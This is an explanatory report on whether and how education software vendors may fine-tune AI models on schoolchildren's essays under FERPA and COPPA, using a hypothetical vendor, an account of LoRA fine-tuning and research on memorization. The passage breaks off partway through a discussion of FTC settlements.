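# Consent and data protection when AI models are fine-tuned on schoolchildren's data

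## Student data, fine-tuning and who decides

Companies that supply software to schools hold extensive records of children's writing, speech and online behaviour, which they can use to train AI models. They usually do this by fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a language model that already works on general text and trains it further on a smaller, specialized set of records, such as essays with a teacher's comments. Whether a company may do this with schoolchildren's work depends on how it uses the work and who agreed to it. The rules vary with the child's age and country, and they are harder to apply because a model can memorize some of its training data.

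Most education AI companies say they do not train models on classwork, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (August 2025). Two large AI developers have since put similar promises into contracts. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that Microsoft signed a binding agreement with an academy of the American Federation of Teachers, a US union, in September 2026, and that Anthropic signed one aligned with the same standard in November. Outside such agreements, companies' practices are often unclear. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) points out that teachers who upload material to a school's AI tool frequently cannot tell whether it will be used to train the next model.

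### What school platforms hold

Student data is information about an identifiable student, including the student's own work. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, runs Student Privacy Compass, a site for schools and vendors. The site's guide, *The EdTech Service Provider's Guide to Student Privacy* (2025), lists what education records commonly contain: grades, attendance, disciplinary history and special-education arrangements, but also work that students submit online, messages between students and teachers, and logs of how students use a system. These logs may record when a child logged in, how long a task took, how many attempts it needed, which links the child clicked and where the cursor paused.

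AI tutors create more kinds of student data. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), the contract that Microsoft signed, extends "student data" to the prompts a student types, the answers the software returns, audio and video, and "memory files", the facts a chatbot stores about a user between sessions.

Much of this material contains personal information that nobody asked for. Sparks gives the hypothetical example of an essay about a holiday that also describes a family quarrel and shows signs of a learning disability. Click logs can be just as personal. CoSN, an association of school technology officers, warns in *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student* that a tutoring system could infer anxiety from hesitation, changed answers and slow responses. CoSN argues that collecting fewer kinds of data would not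 by itself prevent this.

Vendors have understandable reasons to want student data for training. Children's writing differs from most published text, and a model trained on more of it should respond to it better. Kristen DiCerbo, chief learning officer of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, told Axios that training on a diverse set of student data would make models less biased, but that there are trade-offs. Student Privacy Compass says that large, detailed datasets may improve a model's performance, but that under privacy principles a company should collect no more than the educational purpose needs.

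### Three uses of one essay

Suppose a student submits an essay through a school's writing software. The vendor could do three different things with it, and people often don't distinguish between them when they argue about "using student data for AI".

A vendor could use a student's essay only to deliver the service. The software runs the essay through a model and returns comments, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) do not change. This is still delivery if the vendor rents the model from another company and sends the essay to that company's servers, provided that the company uses the essay only to generate the comments.

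The vendor could train its own model by copying the student's stored essay into a training set and using it to change the model's weights. The changed model could then serve other schools, including schools the student never attended, and it would still exist after the vendor deleted the essay.

The vendor could also pass the student's essay to another company for training. That company would then hold a copy, and the essay may influence a model that neither the school nor the vendor controls.

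Contracts and public statements often blur these uses. Student Privacy Compass treats the phrase "data may be used to improve our services" as a red flag when nothing limits it to educational purposes. A vendor could read it as permission to fix a slow web page or to train a model. The National Academy for AI Instruction addresses part of this problem by defining training broadly, as any use of data to "develop, fine-tune, update, improve, or otherwise alter" a model's weights, parameters or behaviors. But its standard still lets companies make "product improvements" with de-identified technical data about how the software runs, as long as they do not train generative models on it.

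Other statements are precise but narrow. DiCerbo told Axios that Khan Academy's classroom content does not train the foundational models underneath its tutor, Khanmigo. A promise like this covers the large underlying models, so a school would have to ask separately about any smaller models a vendor trains for itself. Axios also reported that ChatGPT Edu, the education edition of OpenAI's chatbot, does not train on student data, while some consumer versions of ChatGPT and other chatbots have different policies. A teacher who pastes an essay into a personal account may therefore put it under different rules without noticing.

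### An invented example

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these uses. A vendor sells writing software to a school district in the United States and a school in Ireland. It holds 20,000 essays, ten from each of 2,000 students aged 9 to 14. It wants to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter open model (one whose weights anyone can download) to give feedback on new writing.

- **Version A:** the vendor trains the model itself, on computers it controls.
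- **Version B:** the vendor sends the essays to a model provider, a company that supplies AI models, and the provider does the training. Whether the provider may also use the essays for its own models would depend on the contract between them.

The vendor is fictional, but a project of this size is ordinary. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) describes fine-tuning two open models, of 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, on only 1,903 pieces of student-written feedback. *FeedEval* (2026) describes training 8-billion-parameter models to score essays and give feedback together, and using models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters to revise the essays.

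*Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* attributes the popularity of small open models in education partly to low cost and partly to better data privacy. A vendor with a capable small model of its own doesn't have to send each day's classwork to an outside company. But it has to train that model on something, and the most useful material it has is the essays children have already written. A vendor could therefore defend version A on the same privacy grounds that a parent could use to object to it.

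### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In training, a program runs a piece of real text through the model, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The initial training, or pretraining, repeats this over an enormous general collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and repeats this process on the new records, often going through the whole set several times.

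For a feedback model, each record might be an essay followed by a teacher's comments. The developer can train the model to predict the whole record or only the comments. Either way, training makes many tiny adjustments to the model's weights rather than storing the essays as files, so it is hard to tell afterwards which child's work had which effect.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs fewer computing resources. A model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes an original matrix W and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. (Developers also multiply BA by a constant.) B starts out filled with zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before.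 Training changes only A and B.

The saving comes from the shapes of A and B. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million weights. If B has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2,048 columns, together they have 32,768 weights, less than 1 percent as many. The number 8 is the "rank", and a developer can raise it to give the correction more weights. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that training produces from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On a model with 355 million parameters, they trained only 0.8 million and reached an average score of 89.0 on a standard set of language tests, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

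Later work supports using LoRA for jobs like the hypothetical vendor's. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the developer applies it to all of the model's layers. LoRA does worse when the dataset holds more information than the added weights can store.

LoRA also lets a vendor keep the added weights, known as an adapter, in a separate file. That file is the only part of the system that the children's essays changed, and a single server can hold many adapters and switch between them. The vendor could train one adapter on the American essays and another on the Irish ones, and later withdraw either without changing the base model. It could also merge the adapter into the base model and distribute the result as one file, which would make the children's contribution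 much harder to withdraw.

### A few thousand records and the web

One student's writing makes up a far larger share of the invented vendor's fine-tuning data than it would of a large chatbot's training data. If an essay runs to 400 tokens, the vendor's 20,000 essays come to 8 million tokens, and one student's ten essays are one part in 2,000. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The same ten essays would be less than one part in 3 billion of that text.

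A model can also have enough capacity to store a small fine-tuning dataset in full, which it lacks for its pretraining data. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit per token. On those figures, the 15 trillion tokens contain roughly 500 times more information than the eight-billion-parameter model could store, so training has to favour patterns that many documents share. The 20,000 essays contain about 8 million bits, and a one-billion-parameter model could store 3.6 billion, some 450 times as much. Even an adapter with 10 million parameters could store the essays' information at the more cautious 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites.

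This arithmetic is crude because Morris and colleagues measured models trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model has already used much of its capacity in pretraining. A model with room for the essays also will not necessarily store them. The experimental evidence is mixed. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found more memorization with smaller training sets, while *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that small specialized sets may reduce it without removing the risk.

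Another difference, unrelated to capacity, is how easily people can work out whose writing the data might include. Nobody can list everyone whose writing appears in a web-scale collection. But the hypothetical vendor's model draws on the work of 2,000 children in one district and one school, so a classmate, teacher or relative who knows this has a short list of children whose work might be included.

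### Who can agree to what

Five parties have a stake in the vendor's plan. The student wrote the essays. The parent or guardian usually exercises legal rights for a younger child. The school, or in the United States often the district, chose the software and signed the contract. The vendor holds the essays. The model provider supplies the model the vendor builds on and, in version B, also receives the essays.

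It can be unclear who may accept terms on a school's behalf. Student Privacy Compass notes that most districts let only a few people, such as the superintendent, sign contracts, yet individual teachers accept online terms with a click, and those terms may be unenforceable. European law classifies organizations by function. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. The National Academy for AI Instruction uses the same terms in its American standard. Where the law requires parental consent for a child under 13, the standard requires the AI company to obtain it if the company is a controller, and the school to obtain it if the company is only a processor.

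Permission itself can take three forms, which people tend to call "consent" indiscriminately:

- **Consent** is agreement by the parent or the student, who could have refused. For younger children US law asks for verifiable parental consent, obtained by a method reasonably designed to show that the person agreeing really is the parent.
- **School authorization** is the school's agreement in place of the parent's. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, accepts it for children under 13 within an educational context, as Student Privacy Compass explains. A parent may never see the form.
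- **A legal basis that needs no consent** is a rule that permits the use directly, on conditions. US education-records law, for instance, lets a school share records with a contractor that does work the school's own staff would otherwise do. European law has several bases of this kind, among them tasks in the public interest.

In practice, these arrangements differ in who can stop the plan. Where parental consent is required, a parent can stop it by refusing. Under school authorization, the parent has to persuade the school, and where the law requires no consent, an objection counts only if the law separately provides a right to object. Permission of any kind is also given for a particular purpose. The families and schools in the invented example accepted software that comments on children's writing. Training a model on that writing is a secondary use, meaning a use for a different purpose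 from the one the vendor collected it for.

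## US education-records law (FERPA)

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) is the main federal law on school records in the United States. It entitles parents to see their children's education records and generally stops a school from giving those records to outsiders without a parent's written consent. The detailed rules are in Part 99 of Title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears in full on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page. Part 99 does not mention AI, so whether a vendor may train a model on a child's essay depends on general rules about when a school may share records and what the recipient may do with them.

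FERPA binds schools and districts that receive money from programs the Department of Education runs, so it does not cover private schools that take no such money. It mostly does not bind software companies directly either. Their duties come from the school, which may share records only on certain conditions and answers to the Department if the vendor ignores them. In the invented example, FERPA protects the American district's essays but not the Irish school's.

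### Is an essay or a chat an education record?

An education record must directly relate to a student and be maintained by the school or a party acting for the school. The format does not matter, since Part 99 covers handwriting, computer files, video and audio. An essay saved under a student's name clearly relates to that student, so any dispute is likely to be about what counts as "maintained".

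The Supreme Court interpreted FERPA's term "maintained" in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002). Students in Owasso marked one another's papers and called out the grades to the teacher, and a parent argued that this disclosed education records without consent. The Court disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), it held that the grades were not "maintained" at least until the teacher entered them in a gradebook. The Court associated the word with records kept in a filing cabinet in a school's records room. It declined to decide whether FERPA protects the grades on assignments that students have handed in.

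An essay stored on a writing platform is probably an education record, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. A vendor could cite *Owasso* to argue that everyday classwork is too short-lived to qualify, but that argument is weak for most school software. The papers in *Owasso* passed between desks during a lesson, whereas a writing platform may keep an essay in the student's account for years on the school's behalf. When the Department later amended Part 99 to reflect the case, it excluded only grades on peer-marked papers before a teacher has collected and recorded them.

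The same reasoning applies when software saves a student's chat with an AI tutor to the student's account. A tool that needs no login is different. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014), its main guidance for schools that buy software, gives the example of interactive exercises that students complete without logging in and from which the vendor receives no protected information.

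Words that a child types straight into a vendor's software can still be an education record, because the definition includes material held by a party acting for the school. A company that a district hires to comment on its students' essays fits that description well. The vendor might object that the school never disclosed anything, and the 2014 guidance leaves some room for this, since under that guidance FERPA may not cover everything a service collects from students.

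FERPA can still cover an essay after the child's name is removed. Part 99 protects any information that would let a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify the student with reasonable certainty. It also lists voiceprints and handwriting as examples of biometric records, so recordings and scanned handwritten pages are harder to de-identify than typed text.

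### What written consent has to contain

If no exception applies, the school needs written consent before it discloses identifiable information. Under § 99.30, the parent must sign and date a consent that specifies the records, states the purpose of the disclosure and identifies the recipient or class of recipients. An electronic signature is acceptable if it identifies and authenticates the person giving it. For the invented vendor, a proper form would mention the children's essays and the training of a feedback model, and in version B it would also mention the model provider. A general agreement to "the use of educational technology" would be far too general to meet these requirements.

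The right to consent passes from parent to student when the student turns 18 or enters college, whichever happens first. All 2,000 students in the example are between 9 and 14, so their parents would decide. A nine-year-old would gain the right nine years later, and the vendor might have sold several versions of the model by then. Part 99 has no procedure for withdrawing consent to a disclosure that has already happened.

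### The school official exception

For classroom software, schools usually rely on an exception instead of collecting forms. A school may share records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them. The term sounds as if it means teachers and counsellors, but the Department extended it to outside contractors in a rule published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). A contractor qualifies if it meets these conditions:

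- It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
- It is under the school's "direct control" in how it uses and maintains the records.
- It uses the records only for the purposes for which the school disclosed them, and does not pass them on unless the school has authorized it to do so and FERPA otherwise permits it.

The school must also tell parents each year how it decides who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest. It does not have to name the vendors or record these disclosures in the log that FERPA requires for many other disclosures, so a parent who inspects the log may find no mention of the writing software.

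Part 99 does not define direct control. In its 2014 guidance, the U.S. Department of Education explains that schools can usually establish it through a contract. A written agreement is not strictly necessary, and terms of service that a district accepts online may be enough if they restrict the vendor properly. Because control in this sense is a matter of legal obligation, a district can have it without any technical means of checking what the vendor does with its copy of the essays. Much therefore depends on the wording of the contract.

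Commenting on essays is work that a school would otherwise give to its teachers. Training a language model is harder to describe that way, since few districts would assign employees to build one. A district could still commission a model for its own classrooms, as it might commission a reading test, and the vendor would then be doing the district's work. The exception fits poorly if the vendor wants the model for its general business.

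Even if a district lists "AI training" among a vendor's permitted purposes, FERPA may still prohibit it. The guidance lets a vendor reuse protected information only as the school directs and as FERPA permits. The work must still be a school function, and the vendor must have a legitimate educational interest in the records.

It also matters who at the school gives permission, as an episode in the summer of 2026 showed. Anthropic had launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its AI model for individual schoolteachers, with examples of teachers using it to analyze student data. A school district employee who writes online as drjoephillips objected in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District* that the examples encouraged teachers to work with assessment results, attendance information and even notes from special-education meetings.

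On August 28, Anthropic corrected its announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, to state that using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district, and rewrote the examples to use de-identified data. The same day, it launched a version for whole schools and districts, whose leaders accept the terms centrally (Anthropic, *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, 2026). Sparks reported that, in practice, a teacher who uploaded student work without further district approval might breach FERPA.

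Anthropic had promised not to train its models on these conversations, and the correction did not change that. The promise limited what the company would do with an essay after receiving it, but the teacher still needed authority to send it. Under the school official exception, that authority comes from the school or district, so a teacher clicking "I accept" does not make a software company a school official.

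### Two readings of "improving the service"

The Department allows vendors some use of student data to improve their services. In one example from the 2014 guidance, a district buys email, calendar and document software. The vendor may use student data, even in identifiable form, "to improve its delivery of these applications", including for spam filtering and usage monitoring. But it may use only data without direct or indirect identifiers to create new products.

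In another example, an online tutoring company collects metadata such as time online, success rates and keystrokes. Once it has removed all identifying details, including the school and most geographic information, the company may use the metadata to develop new learning products, unless its agreement with the district forbids this.

The U.S. Department of Education then published model contract terms under the same title as the guidance, *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2015), and revised them in March 2016. The terms include a recommended clause that lets the vendor use data to provide its services and "for improving services under this Agreement". Neither document covers training language models. The Department's website still dates the guidance to February 2014 and the model terms to March 2016.

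A vendor can read "improving" to include fine-tuning. The district bought software that gives feedback on writing, and a model fine-tuned on the district's essays should give better feedback. Spam filters, the Department's own example, commonly learn from the messages they sort. The vendor could argue that if a company may use identifiable email to improve a filter, it may also use identifiable essays to improve a feedback model. On this view, improvement is part of the function that the school outsourced, because a contractor can be expected to learn from its work.

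The opposing reading is that the vendor is pursuing its own purpose, because it can sell the fine-tuned model to other districts and keep it after the contract ends. The recommended clause covers services "under this Agreement", which most naturally means the services this district is paying for. Two other clauses in the model terms support this reading. One gives the vendor a limited license to use data solely to perform its obligations, and the other requires it to destroy or return the data when it is no longer needed for the specified purpose.

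The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a companion law, also supports the narrower reading. It requires districts to notify parents, and let them opt out, when someone collects students' personal information for marketing or sale, but it exempts information used exclusively to develop, evaluate or provide educational products. Congress therefore provided for product development in that law, while FERPA's school official exception contains nothing similar.

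The narrower reading seems stronger for a model that serves other customers, because in its examples the Department permits identifiable data for running the existing service but requires de-identified data for new products. The vendor has a better case if it trains a LoRA adapter on one district's essays, uses it only for that district and deletes it when the contract ends. Many products would fall between these cases. A feedback model shared by all customers is both the service the district bought and a product the vendor sells elsewhere, and the guidance contains no test for separating the two.

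### The studies exception

A school may also disclose records without consent to an organization conducting a study for it or on its behalf to improve instruction, develop predictive tests or administer student aid. Part 99 does not exclude companies, and the school does not have to initiate the study, so a vendor could propose one. Testing whether a fine-tuned model helps children revise their essays might well count as a study to improve instruction.

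The conditions make it difficult to turn such a study into a product. The school and the organization must sign a written agreement that sets out the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the information the school will disclose. The organization may use identifiable information only for that purpose. It must ensure that only its representatives with a legitimate interest can identify students or parents, and it must destroy the identifiable information by a stated deadline.

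Deleting the essay files would normally satisfy the last requirement, but a model trained on them may have memorized passages. Part 99 contains no rule on whether the vendor must also destroy the model. If the model can reproduce a child's identifying details, the vendor probably has not destroyed the information, and giving other schools access could break the rule against identification by outsiders. The studies exception therefore suits a time-limited experiment in which the model stays with the researchers, but offers much less support for a model that the vendor keeps selling.

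### De-identified records

De-identification is the clearest way for vendors to train models on education records under FERPA. Under § 99.31(b), a school, or a party that has received records from it, may release them without consent after removing all personally identifiable information. Whoever releases the records must first reasonably determine that nobody can identify a student from them, taking into account repeated releases and other reasonably available information. FERPA does not limit the purposes for which de-identified records may be used. The U.S. Department of Education's model terms allow the use of de-identified data for product development and include a comment that there is "nothing wrong" with other uses either, though a contract can still prohibit these uses.

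Under the model terms, the vendor must remove names, dates of birth, demographic details, locations and school identifiers, among other things, and promise not to re-identify anyone. It may pass the data on only to parties that make the same promise.

De-identification is easier with the login times and success rates in the Department's tutoring example than with 20,000 essays, since a child's account of a family event can identify the family without naming anyone. Part 99 also lets the vendor decide whether the records are safe to release, even though the vendor wants to use them. The standard is what a reasonable person would determine, so a mistake does not automatically break the law, but it would be hard to defend only running a script that deletes names.

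### Applying FERPA to versions A and B

In version A, the vendor trains the model on its own computers. It already holds the American district's essays as a school official, so training involves no new transfer of records. The main constraint is that the vendor may use the essays only for the purposes for which the district disclosed them. If the district asks for a model for its own students and the contract keeps the model under the district's control, the vendor can reasonably argue that it doesn't need parental consent. If the vendor plans to offer the model to other schools, it is safer to de-identify the essays properly or get signed consent from parents.

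In version B, the vendor sends the essays to a model provider, which is a further disclosure. The district must have authorized the vendor to pass on records on its behalf, and the transfer must fit one of FERPA's exceptions. A provider that trains only the vendor's model and accepts the same restrictions resembles an ordinary subcontractor. Its position is no better than the vendor's in version A, because hiring a subcontractor does not widen the purpose for which the district shared the essays. If the provider also uses identifiable essays for its own models, that use serves neither the district nor the original purpose, and parental consent is the only realistic basis for it.

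### Enforcement

A parent who believes a vendor has misused an essay cannot sue under FERPA. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the law creates no private right of action. The parent can complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office within 180 days of the violation, or of when the parent knew or reasonably should have known about it. The later date matters because families may learn about training long after it happens.

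If the office finds that a school broke the rules, it tells the school what it must do and gives it time to comply voluntarily. The Department can withhold payments, seek a cease-and-desist order or end the school's eligibility for funds only if the school fails to comply. The school faces these measures even when the vendor caused the problem.

The Department of Education has one sanction aimed at vendors. If a vendor improperly passes on identifiable records, the school or district that supplied them must deny it access to such records for at least five years, though other districts can keep using the vendor. The same ban applies to an organization that fails to destroy the data from a study.

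The bar does not clearly cover version A. A vendor that trains its own model without permission breaks the limit on what it may use the essays for, but it has not passed them to anyone, and the provisions on investigating and barring outside parties do not mention internal misuse. In version B, an unauthorized transfer of the same essays would trigger the bar. A parent might argue that version A also leads to disclosure if the finished model reveals a child's details to its users, since Part 99 defines disclosure as communicating identifiable information "by any means". The parent would need evidence of what the model had revealed.

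The lack of private lawsuits also helps explain why so many of these questions remain open. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts interpret FERPA more often in side disputes, such as whether one party to a lawsuit may obtain school records, than in cases brought to enforce it against schools. Vendors and districts must therefore rely on the Department's guidance and their own reading of the regulation.

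The U.S. Department of Education has recently used FERPA more actively in disputes over parents' access to records, which is a separate part of the law from its limits on vendors. Walsh (2026), in *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights*, reports that federal officials increasingly cite student privacy laws in disputes with districts over transgender students, and that the Justice Department has joined the effort. In August 2025, for example, the Department of Education opened an investigation into a district whose policies stopped staff from telling parents about a student's "transgender status".

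### The delayed amendments

The U.S. Department of Education has planned for years to update Part 99, the FERPA regulations. It held listening sessions with education and advocacy groups in February 2022, and announced in a fall 2024 statement of its regulatory plans that a proposed rule would address the concerns they raised. The expected publication date has moved repeatedly. NAICU (2023), an association of private colleges, reported a target of April 2023. *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025), from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, listed January 2026.

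The latest target date for the proposal was September 2026. *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, lists what the proposal should cover: the definition of education records, disclosures to outside vendors, requests from law enforcement, complaint procedures and enforcement. The first two could settle whether FERPA protects a stored chat and how far a vendor may reuse it. Nixon Peabody adds that the proposal might let parents sue schools, but a regulation probably could not create a right that the Supreme Court did not find in the statute.

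The Department does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026, and it is unclear what procedure it will use. Nixon Peabody describes a negotiated rulemaking, in which the Department first discusses a draft with affected groups, but NAICU's *Administration Unveils Plans for Multiple Rulemakings, Civil Rights Overhaul* (2026) lists five planned negotiations and does not include FERPA. Until the Department finishes a new rule, vendors and schools must follow regulations last substantially revised in 2011. The delay also affects the Federal Trade Commission's rules on school authorization, which the Commission put off to avoid conflicting with the Department's new rule.

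## US children's online privacy law (COPPA) and its enforcement

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) regulates companies directly, whereas FERPA reaches most software vendors only through the schools they serve. COPPA requires an online service to tell parents what information it collects from children under 13 and to get their consent before collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act and writes the detailed regulation, the COPPA Rule. The FTC (2025) published its latest amendments to the Rule on April 22, 2025, and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them. Its explanation of the amendments briefly addresses AI training.

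### Whom COPPA binds

COPPA applies to companies that operate commercial websites, apps or other online services for children under 13. It also applies to operators of general services who actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The hypothetical vendor sells writing software for students aged 9 to 14, so it would struggle to argue that its product is not for children. The COPPA Rule exempts nonprofits that fall outside the FTC's general authority, so some education nonprofits may not be covered.

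The Rule defines a child without regard to nationality, and the Rule covers services that trade with foreign countries. If the vendor is American, it may therefore have COPPA duties to the Irish school's pupils in addition to its duties under European law.

Personal information includes a child's name, email address, a persistent identifier such as a cookie number, and any photo, video or recording that contains the child's face or voice. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. Other information about a child or parent counts if the operator collects it online from the child and combines it with one of these identifiers. An essay about a family quarrel, saved in a named student account, fits this definition. It is less clear whether an essay about volcanoes does, because it may contain nothing about the child, but the account details attached to it are still personal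 information.

COPPA covers only what a company collects from children themselves, such as an essay a child types into a vendor's software. When a teacher pastes the same essay into a chatbot, the chatbot company receives it from an adult, so COPPA probably does not apply, although FERPA still limits what the teacher may send.

### Notice and verifiable parental consent

Before collecting a child's information, an operator must send the parent a notice that states what it wants to collect, how it will use the information, and which third parties or types of third party will receive it and why. The operator must also post an online notice that includes its policy on keeping and deleting children's data.

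The parent must then give verifiable consent, for which the Rule accepts several methods:

- a signed form that the parent returns by mail, fax or scan
- a card payment or similar transaction that alerts the account holder
- a phone or video call with trained staff
- a check of the parent's government ID, or questions that a child of 12 could not easily answer
- an email or text message with a further confirming step, but only if the operator does not disclose children's information to others

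The vendor in version A could use the last method, which is cheap. In version B, the vendor sends the essays to another company, so it would probably need one of the more demanding methods.

An operator also needs new consent for any material change in how it uses children's information. The invented vendor would have to ask again before training a model on the essays if its original notices did not mention training. Parents can at any time review what an operator has collected, refuse further use and have the information deleted.

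COPPA's exceptions to parental consent are too narrow to cover most model training. An operator may collect a persistent identifier without consent to support its "internal operations", such as keeping a site working, but only if it collects no other personal information. It may also use a recording of a child's voice to answer the child's request, but it must then delete the recording immediately and so cannot keep it to train a speech model.

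### Disclosing data for AI training

Parents have long been able to consent to an operator's own use of their child's information while refusing disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. Under the 2025 amendments, an operator must get separate verifiable parental consent for any disclosure that is not integral.

Two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urged the FTC not to treat AI training as integral. The FTC agreed that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral and said they need consent under the new provision.

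This statement is in the commentary published with the amendments, and the Rule itself does not mention AI training. The commentary is good evidence of how the FTC intends to apply the Rule, but a court would not have to give it the same force as the Rule's text. The FTC also declined to list which disclosures are integral, because the answer depends on the service. A company could argue that its product cannot work without a particular kind of training. That would be hard to show for feedback software, because the FTC defines integral disclosures as those necessary to provide what the customer asked for, and software can comment on a child's essay without another company training a model on it.

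Several industry groups objected that a second request would tire parents without adding much protection. The FTC decided that the second request would help parents choose more deliberately, but let companies include it in the same sign-up process. The parent must agree to disclosure through a distinct action, without being misled or pressured by the company. The FTC also repeated its 1999 position that an operator cannot make a child's participation depend on consent to disclosure. A parent should therefore be able to refuse training by an outside provider without losing the feedback software.

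### When a vendor trains its own model

The FTC's statement on AI training does not cover a vendor that uses students' essays only on its own computers, because no third party receives them. The COPPA Rule still limits why and for how long the vendor may keep them.

In 2024 the FTC proposed that operators could keep children's information only for the specific purposes for which they collected it and "not for a secondary purpose". Consumer Reports welcomed the proposal as a way to stop unexpected uses such as profiling. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving a product would count as a secondary purpose. The FTC replied that it had meant any purpose the operator had not disclosed in its online notice. It said an operator could collect information to improve its service if it listed that purpose, explained why it needed to keep the information and set a time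 for deleting it. The FTC then removed the "secondary purpose" wording as unnecessary and confusing.

This leaves room for in-house training if the vendor states the purpose and gets the required permission. "Improving" a service may not include building a model to sell to other schools, a case the FTC did not discuss. A vendor would therefore be safer naming model training and the model's intended customers than relying on a general reference to improvement.

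The ban on indefinite retention would affect vendors more. A company that fine-tunes models may want to keep its training set so it can repeat the process when a better base model appears. Under the amended Rule, it must set a date for deleting children's essays. It may keep them for a fixed period after a child stops using the service if it has a business need and explains this in its published policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the FTC to limit retention to what is necessary and proportionate for the service the child or parent requested. The FTC declined, partly because the Rule already limits how much an operator may collect.

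Under COPPA, an operator may not require a child to disclose more information than an activity reasonably needs, but this limit does little to prevent reuse of what is collected. It would stop a writing program from demanding an unnecessary voice recording, but the program needs a child's essay to comment on it. Once the essay has been properly collected, the vendor's disclosed purposes and deletion schedule matter more than the limit on collection.

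The Rule also gives parents less choice about in-house training than about disclosure to third parties. It requires a separate choice only for disclosure, so a vendor could ask for consent to feedback and in-house training in a single request. A parent who wanted the feedback but not the training might have to accept or refuse both.

Whether a trained model counts as retained information is also unresolved. The Rule does not address model weights, and the FTC did not discuss them in its commentary on deletion. The Rule defines deletion as removing personal information so that it is not kept "in retrievable form" and cannot be retrieved in the normal course of business. If ordinary prompts can make a model produce a child's address, the vendor probably has not deleted that address. If only a researcher using a specialized attack could recover it, the vendor could argue that nobody would retrieve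 it in the normal course of business.

### School authorization

The FTC lets schools authorize data collection on parents' behalf because a vendor that serves whole classrooms would have difficulty getting consent from every parent. This arrangement comes from the agency's guidance and is not in the Rule. The FTC (2023) explained, when it announced its case against the classroom platform Edmodo, that the company must give the school notice of its practices and that the school can authorize collection and use only for an educational purpose. If the company wants the data for a commercial purpose such as advertising, it must get consent directly from parents.

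The FTC warned companies not to use student data for purposes unrelated to education in a policy statement on educational technology on May 19, 2022. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) noted that all five commissioners voted for the statement and that it restated existing duties. The firm expected the policy to survive changes of administration, and the FTC still cited it as current guidance in the 2025 amendments.

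In 2024, the FTC proposed adding an exception to the COPPA Rule that would let a school's permission replace a parent's. The proposal also defined "school" and "school-authorized education purpose", and the second definition could have settled whether training a model is an educational purpose. The FTC dropped these provisions in 2025 because of the planned FERPA amendments, and said it would keep enforcing COPPA under its existing guidance.

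The FTC's order against Edmodo gives some indication of the agency's thinking on educational purposes. The order, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), defines an educational purpose as any use related to a child's education. It excludes commercial uses that have nothing to do with providing the service the school asked for, and gives advertising and building user profiles as examples.

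A vendor could argue that training a better feedback model, unlike advertising to students, is related to the service the school requested because it affects the quality of the comments students receive. A parent could reply that the school requested feedback for its own students, and that building a product for other customers is a separate commercial purpose. This resembles the dispute over "improving the service" under FERPA. The vendor's argument is again stronger for a model that serves only the district whose students wrote the essays.

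### The Kurbo, Edmodo and Alexa cases

Three settlements show how the FTC has used COPPA against companies that unlawfully kept or used children's data. The companies agreed to all three orders, so no court ruled on contested facts, and the orders bind only those companies and people acting with them.

Kurbo was a weight-management app from the company formerly called Weight Watchers. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2022 that the companies behind the app would pay $1.5 million. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said they had marketed it to children as young as eight and illegally collected their personal and health information. According to the FTC (2022), the companies had to destroy any data they had collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents later agreed to let them keep it, and any "affected work product" that used the illegally collected data. The order allowed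 them to keep data later collected from children under 13 for no more than one year after the child last used the app.
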